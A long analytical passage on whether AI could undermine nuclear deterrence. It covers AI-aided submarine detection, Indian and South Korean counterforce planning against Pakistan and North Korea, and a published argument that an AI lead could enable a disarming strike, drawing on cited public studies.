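Wu is less worried about this than most American analysts. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), he judged the risk that a conventional war would accidentally become nuclear to be extremely low, provided both sides took precautions and showed restraint. His earlier finding helps explain this confidence, because a government that is content with uncertain retaliation has little reason to panic when it loses some launchers. But the new silos and warning satellites suggest that Beijing now wants more certainty than it did in the years Wu modelled. If so, the same losses would alarm it more.

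## Whether AI could expose missile submarines

Some of China's nuclear missiles are on submarines, which are much harder to find than launchers on land. According to recent technical studies, AI will probably make submarines somewhat easier to detect, but it will probably not make the sea transparent. This is most reassuring for the United States, which has a large fleet of very quiet submarines, and less so for countries whose submarines are noisier or that keep only one at sea.

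### Why the sea hides submarines

Seawater absorbs radar and most radio waves close to the surface, and light fades within a few hundred metres. Sound travels much further, so navies search mainly by listening. But changes in temperature and pressure bend sound, leaving areas that little of it reaches, and the surface and seabed scatter it. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites measurements off Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, in which a small change of direction altered the loss of sound by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

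Listeners also have to pick out a submarine from the noise of ships, waves and animals. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, ship traffic has recently been raising background noise about tenfold every ten years. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Warming seas may make them even harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas it covers.

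### What each kind of sensor can detect

Passive sonar detects a submarine's own noise, while active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. Other methods detect the submarine's magnetism, its wake, or light reflected from its hull. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, collected published ranges or conditions for each method.

| Method | Reported range or conditions | What AI could add |
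|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed by a ship | 1–6 km for a slow submarine, 3–49 km for a fast one | Separating faint machinery noise from the background |
| Large passive array on the seabed | 5–63 km for a slow submarine, 50–90 km for a fast one | The same, and comparing several arrays |
| Active sonar | About 3.5–5 km in the Yellow Sea, sometimes more | Telling a submarine's echo from others |
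| Magnetic sensor | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for new quantum sensors | Filtering out natural magnetic changes |
| Radar from aircraft or satellites | Fast, shallow submarines in light winds | Recognising faint wake patterns |
| Laser from aircraft or satellites | Clear upper water and no cloud | Sorting reflections |

The passive sonar ranges come from a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands on the way from China's coast to the open Pacific. Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the shorter ranges apply to them. Hearing a submarine also does not reveal its exact position. According to Finabel (2026), a European military organisation, SOSUS at its best could place a submarine only within a circle of about 97 kilometres' radius, an area of nearly 30,000 square kilometres, about the size of Belgium.

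Active sonar can find a submarine that makes almost no noise, but the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so extending a sensor's range from one kilometre to six requires it to detect a signal 216 times weaker. Decoys could easily fool a sensor that sensitive.

Satellites could in principle search for submarines with radar or lasers. A submarine's wake sometimes disturbs the surface enough for radar to detect, but this is much less likely when the submarine is slow or deep, as missile submarines usually are. Lasers cannot penetrate cloud, which covers between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick also points out that any object ten metres across would look like a submarine in satellite laser data.

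In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed most of these technologies and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In his seminar *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors do not address the present limits on detection, and that space sensors and lasers would need implausibly large advances. He based his assessment of AI on unclassified research, so he could have missed a secret breakthrough.

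### How false alarms swamp searchers

Suppose a navy spreads 10,000 listening devices, each with a range of ten kilometres, over three million square kilometres of sea. Each device checks for a submarine once a minute and gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. The devices make 14.4 million checks a day, so they produce 1,440 false alarms a day. If there are five submarines in the area and each sets off ten alarms a day, only about one alarm in 30 is real.

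If AI software cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million without missing more submarines, there would be about 14 false alarms a day and most alarms would be real. But making a detector less sensitive to noise usually makes it miss more quiet submarines. In the published tests that Stefanick reviewed, neural networks classified sounds better than older methods when they had good training data, but they still did worse as the signal weakened. Nobody has thoroughly tested how well they work in different places and seasons.

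Software can also discard alarms that do not fit a plausible course. But above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs begin to join them into courses of submarines that do not exist, and more computing power does not solve this problem. Combining the raw data from many sensors would reveal weaker signals, but this requires sending far more data through the network, which gives an opponent more to disrupt.

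### Results from 2025 and 2026

The US Navy tested AI-aided sonar near Hawaii in July 2026. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that helicopters dropped floating hydrophones, and that Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX software helped the crews identify what they heard. When the hydrophones picked up a new sound, operators labelled it, retrained the software in under five minutes and sent the update back to the helicopter. A crew could monitor eight hydrophones at once, twice as many as before.

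These figures come from Lockheed, which gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They show that the work is faster but not that detection range is longer. That could still matter, because software would keep the skill that Cold War aircrews lost when members changed jobs.

In August 2025, engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute made a much bolder claim, according to Chen, a journalist in Beijing. Their study described an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Asia Times reports that two researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, objected that this would take many layers of linked sensors and probably a lot of data on how particular submarines sound. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the claim may be psychological warfare. No public sea trial supports the 5 percent figure, and even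 if it is right, it would apply only where China has such a sensor network.

### Underwater drones

Drones might overcome the short range of sensors by staying close to a submarine. Horowitz and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019 that autonomous craft could shadow missile submarines. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will improve faster than crewed submarines, which will find it harder and harder to hide.

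Limited endurance is one obstacle to tracking missile submarines with drones. Chinese naval researchers calculated that a large American drone with an improved power source could travel for about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering 2,780 kilometres. At twice that speed, it would run out of energy after about 30 hours. Missile submarines stay at sea for months, so drones would have to follow them in relays.

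Each drone would also have to call its replacement without the submarine hearing. Stefanick assumed, generously, that drones could signal over ten kilometres. At that range, keeping a replacement within reach anywhere in ten million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or under repair. Better AI could help a drone steer and make decisions, but the number needed depends mainly on how far drones can signal quietly.

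Actual programmes are far from that scale. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's Orca, a very large American drone, is about five years late, and that another, Manta Ray, should be operational in a decade. China may be moving faster. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China is developing underwater drones of many sizes, including some larger than any other country has planned.

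### Finding one submarine and tracking them all

Stefanick analysed a hypothetical search by ten American attack submarines for five missile submarines in three million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters. He assumed, in the hunters' favour, that they detect everything within ten kilometres, have no false alarms, meet no resistance, and know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in.

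If the missile submarines stayed still, finding all five would take 63 days. If they moved, even at random, they could enter water the hunters had already searched. The hunters would then need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding any particular submarine, and their chance of finding all five in that time would be 77 percent. Their chance of finding all five within 60 days would be about 10 percent.

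On the same assumptions, the hunters would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one boat within 60 days. After ten days, they would have a 55 percent chance of finding at least one, but only about one chance in 14,000 of finding all five. News that a navy has found one missile submarine is therefore poor evidence that it could carry out a disarming strike.

The hunters would also have to follow each boat they found until they had found the rest. If five hunters each kept contact 90 percent of the time, independently, they would all be in contact at once only 59 percent of the time. Passive sonar makes following difficult because it mainly gives the direction of a sound. To work out the distance, a hunter has to manoeuvre, and it may need to be both faster and quieter than its target. American submarines had that advantage over Soviet ones, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely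 to regain it over Russian or Chinese ones.

A gradual improvement in sonar could still make a large difference to a long search. If AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five boats in 60 days would rise from about 10 percent to 45 percent. The chance of finding them all in ten days would still be below 0.2 percent. Doubling the range with software would be difficult, because sound that spreads evenly in all directions is only a quarter as strong at twice the distance.

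### Measures, countermeasures and the next 20 years

Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than it threatens them. A country defending its own coastal waters can connect sensors to shore by cable, recharge drones nearby and use active sonar freely because it does not need to hide, while a country hunting submarines far from home has to operate quietly.

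The longer a hunter searches, the more likely it is to pass one of these sensors. If defenders find hunters three times as fast as hunters find missile submarines, a hunter has a 75 percent chance of being found before it finds a missile submarine. A missile submarine can also lead a follower past friendly sensors, a practice called delousing. Russia advertises a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres. Mines could also close off likely approaches.

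AI helps the defender with these measures too. Fixed sensors in home waters record the same background all year, and known vessels often pass them, so their recordings make good training data. Software can also generate false submarine sounds, although playing a recording underwater already works fairly well. AI may eventually help engineers build quieter boats. According to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*, the US Navy is exploring this for an attack submarine it would start buying in about 2040.

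Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond, and calls American boats at sea "essentially invulnerable". *AI below the waterline* (2026), published by Brookings, where he is a fellow, agrees that the seas are still far from transparent.

David Stupples, of City St George's, University of London, expects a much faster change. He thinks AI could combine data from many sensors to predict where submarines will go, and that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s, much as radar made aircraft detectable. The comparison with radar is weak, because seawater absorbs radar waves far more than air does. A sensor network covering a whole ocean would also take years to build, and the countries it threatened would see it being built and could prepare jammers and decoys. Erickson (2025) summarises an article by Chinese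 naval officers who think the existing American network is already vulnerable, and that it might stop working if China disabled enough of its parts.

The physics makes Stefanick's view more convincing than Stupples's, but part of his argument depends on sensors and software improving at about the same pace on both sides. A country that fell far behind in AI might not get the defensive benefits he describes. He and Sanchez also rely on public information, and outsiders underestimated how well the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines in the Cold War.

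### Which fleets are most exposed

American missile submarines are quiet and patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, with several at sea at any time. Britain and France each have only four missile submarines and sometimes just one on patrol. China also keeps one on patrol. When a country has only one boat at sea, an enemy that finds it knows where all of them are, because satellites can see the others in port.

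In Stefanick's example, ten hunters searching three million square kilometres would have about a 62 percent chance of finding a single boat within 60 days, compared with a 10 percent chance of finding all five boats. If the single boat could use ten times as much ocean, the chance of finding it would fall to about 9 percent. A lone British or French boat in the Atlantic is therefore much safer than a lone Chinese boat near its own coast, even if all three are equally quiet.

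China's missile submarines are probably not as quiet. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged that the Type 094, China's current missile submarine, was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Chinese sources considered it about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, which dates from the 1970s, and say newer versions of the Type 094 are quieter. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* finds that China has done better with diesel submarines than nuclear ones. National Security Journal reports that RUSI compares the Type 093A, a Chinese nuclear attack submarine, to a 1970s Soviet design, but this comparison is only indirect evidence about the Type 094.

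The Type 094 is noisy, but that does not make it easy to find. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be highly certain of finding these boats once a crisis had begun. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol. Geography would help the American submarines, because Chinese boats have to use shallow seas and narrow straits. *China’s deep difficulty*, published in The Strategist, describes this constraint in Southeast Asian waters.

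China has much less chance of finding American missile submarines. According to Erickson (2026), China's ability to hunt submarines is improving inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but is much more limited beyond it. The American lead in stealth is shrinking but still large. If both navies adopted equally good sonar software, the United States would therefore probably gain more. Sanchez's reassurance may not cover this case because, according to a summary of his article, it applies only to fleets that can already survive.

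China could make its missile submarines much harder to track by sending more of them to sea at once. The United States could spare enough submarines to follow one patrol, but following five could occupy ten or more of its attack submarines if each Chinese boat needed two. It had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war over Taiwan it would need them to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers. As with mobile launchers, the American advantage is greatest before China disperses its force, so a crisis would give Washington a reason to begin following Chinese boats early.

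Ordinary naval fighting could also put missile submarines at risk. American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might sink a missile submarine by mistake, and Beijing could not be sure the sinking was accidental. China would still have its land-based missiles, but Britain has no nuclear forces besides its submarines, so losing its only boat at sea would leave it unable to retaliate until another could sail.

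## India and Pakistan, and the allies facing North Korea

Pakistan and North Korea both have small nuclear forces and border a better-equipped enemy. Short distances make their missile launchers easier to hit. In *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, a study of South Korean strategy, Bowers and Hiim (2021) note that a ballistic missile fired from 500 kilometres away lands in about six minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could have moved anywhere within an area of about 50 square kilometres, compared with 1,250 for a 30-minute flight.

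### India's interest in counterforce

India promises in its published doctrine never to use nuclear weapons first. Clary and Narang (2019) argue in *India's Counterforce Temptations* that India is nevertheless developing ways to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, perhaps before Pakistan has fired any.

India blames Pakistan for sponsoring militants, including those who attacked its parliament in 2001 and those who killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. After the parliament attack, the Indian army planned quick, limited offensives, known as Cold Start, to punish Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response. After the Mumbai attack, Indian leaders decided the plan was too risky to use. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile meant for use against invading troops.

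India threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on its forces. But many analysts doubt that it would respond to a small nuclear strike on Indian tanks in Pakistan by killing millions of people in Pakistani cities. A limited nuclear reply would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities. Clary and Narang think some Indian officials see a massive strike on Pakistan's several dozen long-range weapons as a solution.

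They rely partly on what those officials have said. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in 2016 that Pakistani use of battlefield nuclear weapons would free India to make a "comprehensive first strike". He also described a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it was certain that an enemy was about to launch. B. S. Nagal, a retired general who once commanded India's nuclear forces, has argued for first use, backed by surveillance that could track an enemy's nuclear weapons in any weather. Manohar Parrikar, then defence minister, asked in 2016 why India should bind itself to no first use, but said this was his personal view.

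India's capabilities also grew quickly in the 15 years after it published its doctrine, as Clary and Narang's comparison shows.

| | 2003 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated nuclear warheads | 30–40 | 130–140 |
| Resolution of India's best optical satellites | 5.8 m | 0.65 m |
| Resolution of India's radar satellites | None in orbit | 1 m |
| Maximum range of surveillance drones | 300 km | 1,000 km |

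Satellite images with a resolution of 5.8 metres are almost useless for locating vehicles, but one-metre images can show whether a launcher is at a known site. A drone with moving-target radar could watch a suspected storage site and follow any launcher that left. Pakistan could put anti-aircraft missiles around the site, but that might reveal the site's importance.

India can also buy commercial images. By 2018 the company Planet had about 150 small satellites that could photograph the same place daily, in enough detail to show support vehicles at a missile base. Machine learning is well suited to comparing such pictures from day to day, and India would not need new satellites to do it.

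Former Indian officers told Clary and Narang that part of India's nuclear force could now fire within minutes. Some missiles sit in sealed canisters, probably with their warheads attached. SIPRI still describes India as typically storing warheads apart from launchers, so this readiness may be limited to a small part of the force. But Pakistan can no longer count on seeing India assemble its weapons before an attack.

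Missile defence might make an imperfect strike more tempting. If India destroyed 90 percent of Pakistan's long-range missiles, perhaps five would survive. If interceptors had an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each one, they would have a 33 percent chance of stopping all five. A 90 percent chance of stopping all five would require about 98 percent reliability against each. India's defence research agency has claimed 99.8 percent, a figure Clary and Narang don't believe.

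### How strong is the case?

Clary and Narang think a disarming strike on Pakistan would be exceptionally difficult, and that India is far from being able to carry one out. They expect India to find, at best, a large fraction of Pakistan's weapons. India would also probably have to use nuclear weapons, because it would not know exactly where the launchers were.

ORF, an Indian think tank, published a paper that takes their argument seriously but calls the evidence circumstantial and notes that it contradicts much of the scholarship on Indian doctrine. Much of the evidence has other explanations. India needs long-range missiles to deter China, its satellites have civilian uses, and canisters protect solid fuel from the weather. Menon himself concluded that India should keep its promise of no first use, and he may have raised the possibility of a first strike mainly to make Pakistan more cautious.

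Clary and Narang's strongest argument is that India has spent heavily on accuracy it would not need for retaliation against cities. Successive governments also declined to disown the officials' statements. Influential Indians probably want a counterforce option, but India seems much less likely to have one it would trust.

Pakistan has to plan for the possibility anyway. According to a 2017 Stimson Center commentary, the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, was already building up its own counterforce capabilities. That January, Pakistan tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads past Indian defences. The Ababeel is more useful against interceptors than against surveillance, because an attacker that found one launcher could destroy several warheads at once.

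### The conflict of May 2025

In February 2019 India bombed a suspected militant camp at Balakot, in Pakistan. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 127* (2019) reports that Pakistan launched airstrikes the next day, brought down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot. The two countries fought on a much larger scale in 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India attacked what it called militant sites in Pakistan on 7 May. Both sides then used drones and missiles, and on 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire that day.

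One of the bases was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Another was at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where analysts suspect that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had hit the suspected storage site, but the Indian air force denied it and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak.

These strikes reveal little about India's ability to find mobile launchers, because air bases do not move. An Indian general later said that the army had used AI to combine data from different sensors during the fighting, but he was describing conventional operations. Eight days after the ceasefire, a rocket failure destroyed a new Indian radar surveillance satellite. The government had approved a plan for 52 more surveillance satellites the year before.

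More worryingly, Pakistan could easily have mistaken the attack for a nuclear strike. India used the BrahMos, a fast cruise missile that a Russian defence official once described as able to carry a nuclear warhead. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile approaching Nur Khan was nuclear. No government could reach a considered decision in that time. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which supports the view that governments are cautious even when an attack comes close to their nuclear command. But the strikes were few, and Pakistan had no clear sign that India was attacking its nuclear missiles.

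In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional rockets and missiles. These weapons let Pakistan hit back without using nuclear weapons. But India might hit nuclear launchers by mistake while attacking the conventional ones.

### How much of North Korea's road network the allies could watch

The United States and South Korea have a much larger technical lead over North Korea than India has over Pakistan. Lieber and Press (2017) estimated how well American and allied sensors could monitor North Korea's roads in a war. They assumed that North Korea would keep its launchers in hardened shelters in peacetime and send some out during a conflict.

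They first considered radar satellites, using a digital map of the roads and the mountains that would block the view. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the peninsula could see 90 percent of the roads on average, and each would make about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies shared data from 20 military and intelligence satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. North Korean crews might still drive between shelters during the gap, but they would need to know the satellites' orbits precisely.

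Drones would fill some of the gaps. Four radar drones circling outside North Korea's borders could continuously watch 54 percent of the roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could reach and identify vehicles on 84 percent of the roads within five minutes, if another sensor supplied the location. Together, the eight drones would cover 97 percent.

Even with 97 percent of the roads covered, the chance that 20 launchers spread randomly along them were all on covered stretches would be only about 54 percent. North Korean crews would not choose roads randomly, and they could also keep the launchers in tunnels. An attacker would still have to identify the launchers on covered roads, and radar satellites can tell that a moving vehicle is the size of a truck but not that it is a launcher. The stealthy drones would also have to survive North Korea's air defences.

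Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist quoted in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), doubted that the allies could combine so much data reliably and deliver it in time. AI has since weakened this objection. Loss based a fictional attack on Lieber and Press's calculation and found that AI would improve the hunt for launchers only marginally, but he was judging 2019 software.

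Lieber and Press also modelled strikes on five hypothetical sites in North Korea. In their model, large nuclear weapons exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula, while small, accurate ones exploding higher up killed far fewer. If leaders believed this, they would have one less reason not to strike.

### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it plans to destroy North Korea's with conventional missiles and aircraft if an attack seems imminent, a plan it calls Kill Chain. It would try to intercept any missiles that survived, and would answer an attack by striking North Korea's leaders. Bowers and Hiim explain the strategy partly as insurance against the United States abandoning its ally. South Korea budgeted about $28 billion for these forces for 2020 to 2024, nearly four times as much as in its plan for 2016 to 2020.

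The plan originally allowed 30 minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher. In 2018 an American general said that North Korea could launch a missile in about 12 minutes. If a South Korean missile needs six minutes to arrive, that leaves six to spot the launcher, decide that an attack is coming and give the order. AI could help spot the launcher faster, but deciding whether an attack is coming requires a judgement about North Korea's intentions. North Korea often test-fires missiles, and preparations for a test may look much like preparations for an attack.

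The number of targets is also a problem. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that North Korea has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles, and South Korea could not easily tell which carried nuclear warheads. Bowers and Hiim calculated that South Korea's F-15K fighters could deliver only 86 cruise missiles in a first strike. South Korea also has many ground-based missiles, and one news report said its planned missile force could destroy 70 percent of North Korea's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. If 50 launchers carried nuclear missiles, destroying 70 percent of them would leave 15, and all 50 would have had time to fire.

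South Korea also depends on American surveillance. Bowers and Hiim expected four new radar satellites to give it coverage of its own. If each satellite made 2.5 passes a day, the rate Lieber and Press use, the average gap between passes would be about two hours and 24 minutes, six times the shortest gap with full allied sharing. South Korea launched the last of the four in November 2025.

Panda (2023), in *How Some U.S. Satellite Data Could Aid Japan and South Korea*, recommended giving both allies data from the American satellites that detect missile launches. The three countries began sharing missile warnings in real time that December. These warnings help with interception and civil defence, but they come too late for a pre-emptive strike.

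American help also gives Washington some control. A former US official told Bowers and Hiim that the United States had insisted on keeping control of surveillance, partly because it feared South Korea would drag it into a war. As South Korea's own satellites improve, it will be freer to act alone.

Bowers and Hiim conclude that the strategy may discourage North Korea from making nuclear threats but makes nuclear use more likely in a crisis. North Korea might attack because it wrongly believed a strike was coming. Even if South Korea attacked only nuclear forces, it would have to hit hundreds of military targets, and North Korea's leaders could easily mistake this for an attempt to destroy their government. The threat to kill those leaders adds to the risk, because they would have little reason to hold back if they expected to die, and they might avoid negotiating for fear that a phone call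 would reveal their location.

### North Korea's law and its new missiles

Bowers and Hiim warned in 2021 that North Korea might authorise commanders to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with the country's leaders. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law also allows nuclear use when an attack on the leadership, even a conventional one, seems imminent.

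The law looks like a direct answer to South Korea's threat, although North Korea had feared American attacks on its leaders for much longer. Nobody outside the country knows whether it has a procedure for launching automatically. The same law reserves nuclear decisions for Kim Jong Un, so the threat of automatic launch may be partly a bluff. The Soviet Union kept its similar system, Perimeter, secret, which limited its value as a deterrent. Because North Korea published its law, its enemies have to take the possibility into account. If the procedure is real, it carries the same risk of a mistaken launch as Perimeter did.

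North Korea has also made its missiles faster to launch by developing solid-fuel models, which don't need to be fueled before firing as liquid-fuel missiles usually do. RANE's *North Korea Cultivates Ultimate Deterrence* (2017) describes one of these, the Pukguksong-2, whose tracked launcher can travel off-road. Lieber and Press's calculation covered only roads, so it doesn't account for this off-road movement. CSIS's *Inferring from signaling* lists three more solid-fuel mobile systems, all with shorter ranges, that North Korea tested between May 2019 and March 2020. North Korea launched a missile from a train in 2021 and tested the Hwasong-18, its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile, in 2023.

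Fear of pre-emption may not be the only reason for North Korea's switch to solid fuel, which has practical advantages for any army. But the switch weakens Kill Chain, which depends on striking missiles before launch. Bowers and Hiim think North Korea can add missiles more cheaply than South Korea can add the means to stop them.

### Who has reason to act early

India has a fairly narrow lead over Pakistan, which comes partly from foreign help. Israel supplied drones and one of India's radar satellites, and Russia helped develop the BrahMos missile. Pakistan gets satellites from China, and both India and Pakistan can buy commercial satellite images. North Korea has much less help. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), North Korea's satellite images are too coarse to add much to its military strength, though its cooperation with Russia on space technology has grown.

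Pakistan has a reason to use nuclear weapons early in a losing conventional war, because a few battlefield weapons might stop an Indian advance. It has little reason to begin with an all-out attack, since India would still have enough warheads to destroy Pakistan's cities. If Pakistan feared an Indian disarming strike, it would be more likely to send its launchers into the field than to launch an all-out attack. That prospect would give India a reason to strike before the launchers left their bases.

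In Korea both sides have reason to act early. South Korea's Kill Chain works only if it strikes before North Korea fires. North Korea could use short-range nuclear missiles against South Korean airfields and launchers while holding back its long-range missiles to deter American retaliation. Bowers and Hiim consider this an act of desperation, because the United States might well retaliate anyway. But North Korean leaders who expected to die within minutes might see it as their best chance, and if South Korea understood this, it would have even more reason to strike first.

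## The claim that a large AI lead could end mutual deterrence

India's lead over Pakistan and the allies' lead over North Korea come mostly from money and better hardware. In a June 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that AI could open a similar gap between the largest powers. He thinks that by the mid-2030s a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to destroy a rival superpower's nuclear forces and intercept whatever survived.

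His argument has four premises:

1. A disarming strike is not physically impossible, but no country has been able to afford everything it requires.
2. AI could do most of the intellectual work in designing and producing military hardware, and so cut its cost about tenfold.
3. A country with a large AI lead could then afford worldwide surveillance and large-scale missile defence at the same time.
4. Its rival, still paying the old prices, could not build countermeasures fast enough.

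If all four hold, the leading country could attack without suffering devastating retaliation, and mutual deterrence would fail.

In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale assumes that AI can do most programming and routine office work, but not that it is superhuman. He also assumes that either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. He treats Russia only as a possible target, because it has no significant AI industry.

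### How much cheaper hardware could become

Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, and 21 or 22 percent on administration, law and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to building and launching rockets.

If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of building and launching to fall by 70 to 80 percent.

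Pimpale thinks much of that cost is office work too. His example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. One can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. The rest pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of sales. A large saving is therefore plausible for some components, but part of it would come from ordering thousands of them, which a country could do without AI. Somebody would also still have to run the tests.

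### Interceptors against missiles

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one country pays for an extra weapon with what its opponent pays to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defender can't keep up, because the attacker can always add another missile for a tenth of the cost of stopping it. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

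| Case | Interceptor | Missile | Interceptors needed per missile | Defence spending per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting point | $10 million | $1 million | 1 | $10 |
| Pimpale's AI lead | $100,000 | $1 million | 1 | $0.10 |
| Tenfold cut for the leader only | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| Tenfold cut for both countries | $1 million | $100,000 | 1 | $10 |
| Cheap interceptors in orbit | $100,000 | $1 million | 250 | $25 |

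The example depends on a hundredfold cut in the price of interceptors, although the article forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would only bring the two countries level. The example also depends on the rival's costs staying the same, but a rival could probably use open-weight models to make its own missiles cheaper.

The last row of the table shows a problem with basing interceptors in space, where Pimpale would put tens of thousands of them. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, modelled such a system for the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025. The interceptors need to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, but most are far away when it takes off because they orbit the Earth.

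A Chinese silo missile probably burns for about 190 seconds. If the system takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and respond, an interceptor travelling at four kilometres a second can reach a missile up to 640 kilometres away. Only about one interceptor in 250 would be that close at any moment. Each extra missile in China's densest silo field would therefore require about 250 more interceptors in orbit, and the field's 110 silos would require roughly 27,000.

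At $1.3 million each, the model's best-case price, those interceptors would cost about $35 billion before launch. About a fifth would fail or fall out of orbit every year. Launching them could cost more than building them if Pimpale is right about prices. The part that collides with the missile would weigh about 95 kilograms with its fuel, and launching it would cost about $400,000 at SpaceX's commercial rate. But SpaceX's own costs may be only a fifth of what it charges, so launch prices could fall a long way.

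China could respond with missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds with only a 5 percent increase in weight. On the same assumptions, the silo field would then require about 130,000 interceptors, more than the roughly 100,000 that Pimpale thinks a superpower could afford. Replacing the missiles would take China years. China could also attack the satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study which found that small anti-satellite weapons would have a 40-to-1 cost advantage over undefended interceptors. The weapons that China and Russia have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

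These numbers apply if China launches the whole field at once. Pimpale wants missile defence to deal only with the missiles that survive a first strike, which is much easier. If 11 of the 110 missiles survived, a tenth as many interceptors would be enough. But the attacker would have to choose the size of the system years before knowing how many missiles would survive, and China might launch the silo missiles on warning.

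Ground-based interceptors are also more useful when few warheads survive an attack. The United States has 44, and Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55 percent. CSIS's simulation of an American attack in the 2030s left China with fewer than 30 working warheads. If each interceptor had an independent 55 percent chance of success, firing ten at each of 30 warheads would give a 99 percent chance of stopping them all. The kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the warhead, currently costs about $60 million in today's money, so 300 kill vehicles would cost $18 billion. The United States could already afford that, which suggests that price is not the main obstacle.

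Decoys are a bigger problem. If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the interceptors could not distinguish from it, the United States would need 3,000 interceptors, costing $180 billion. Pimpale's price of $100,000 per interceptor would reduce that to $300 million, but a new decoy or jammer might still defeat all the interceptors in the same way. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that machine learning might be able to recognise decoys, but that rivals could hide the data it needs or distort their missile tests to mislead it.

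### Finding everything without a rehearsal

Winter-Levy and Lalwani had set out the main objections in that interview, seven months before Pimpale's article appeared. They stressed that an attacker would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, because one missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

They also point out that netting, decoys and faster launchers do not require AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to counter such measures faster than its rival can invent new ones. That is persuasive when better software is enough, but if netting hides a launcher from every available sensor, the attacker has to build a new sensor.

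In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon agrees with Loss that nobody could test the complete strike in advance. He concludes that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, would not provide a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one.

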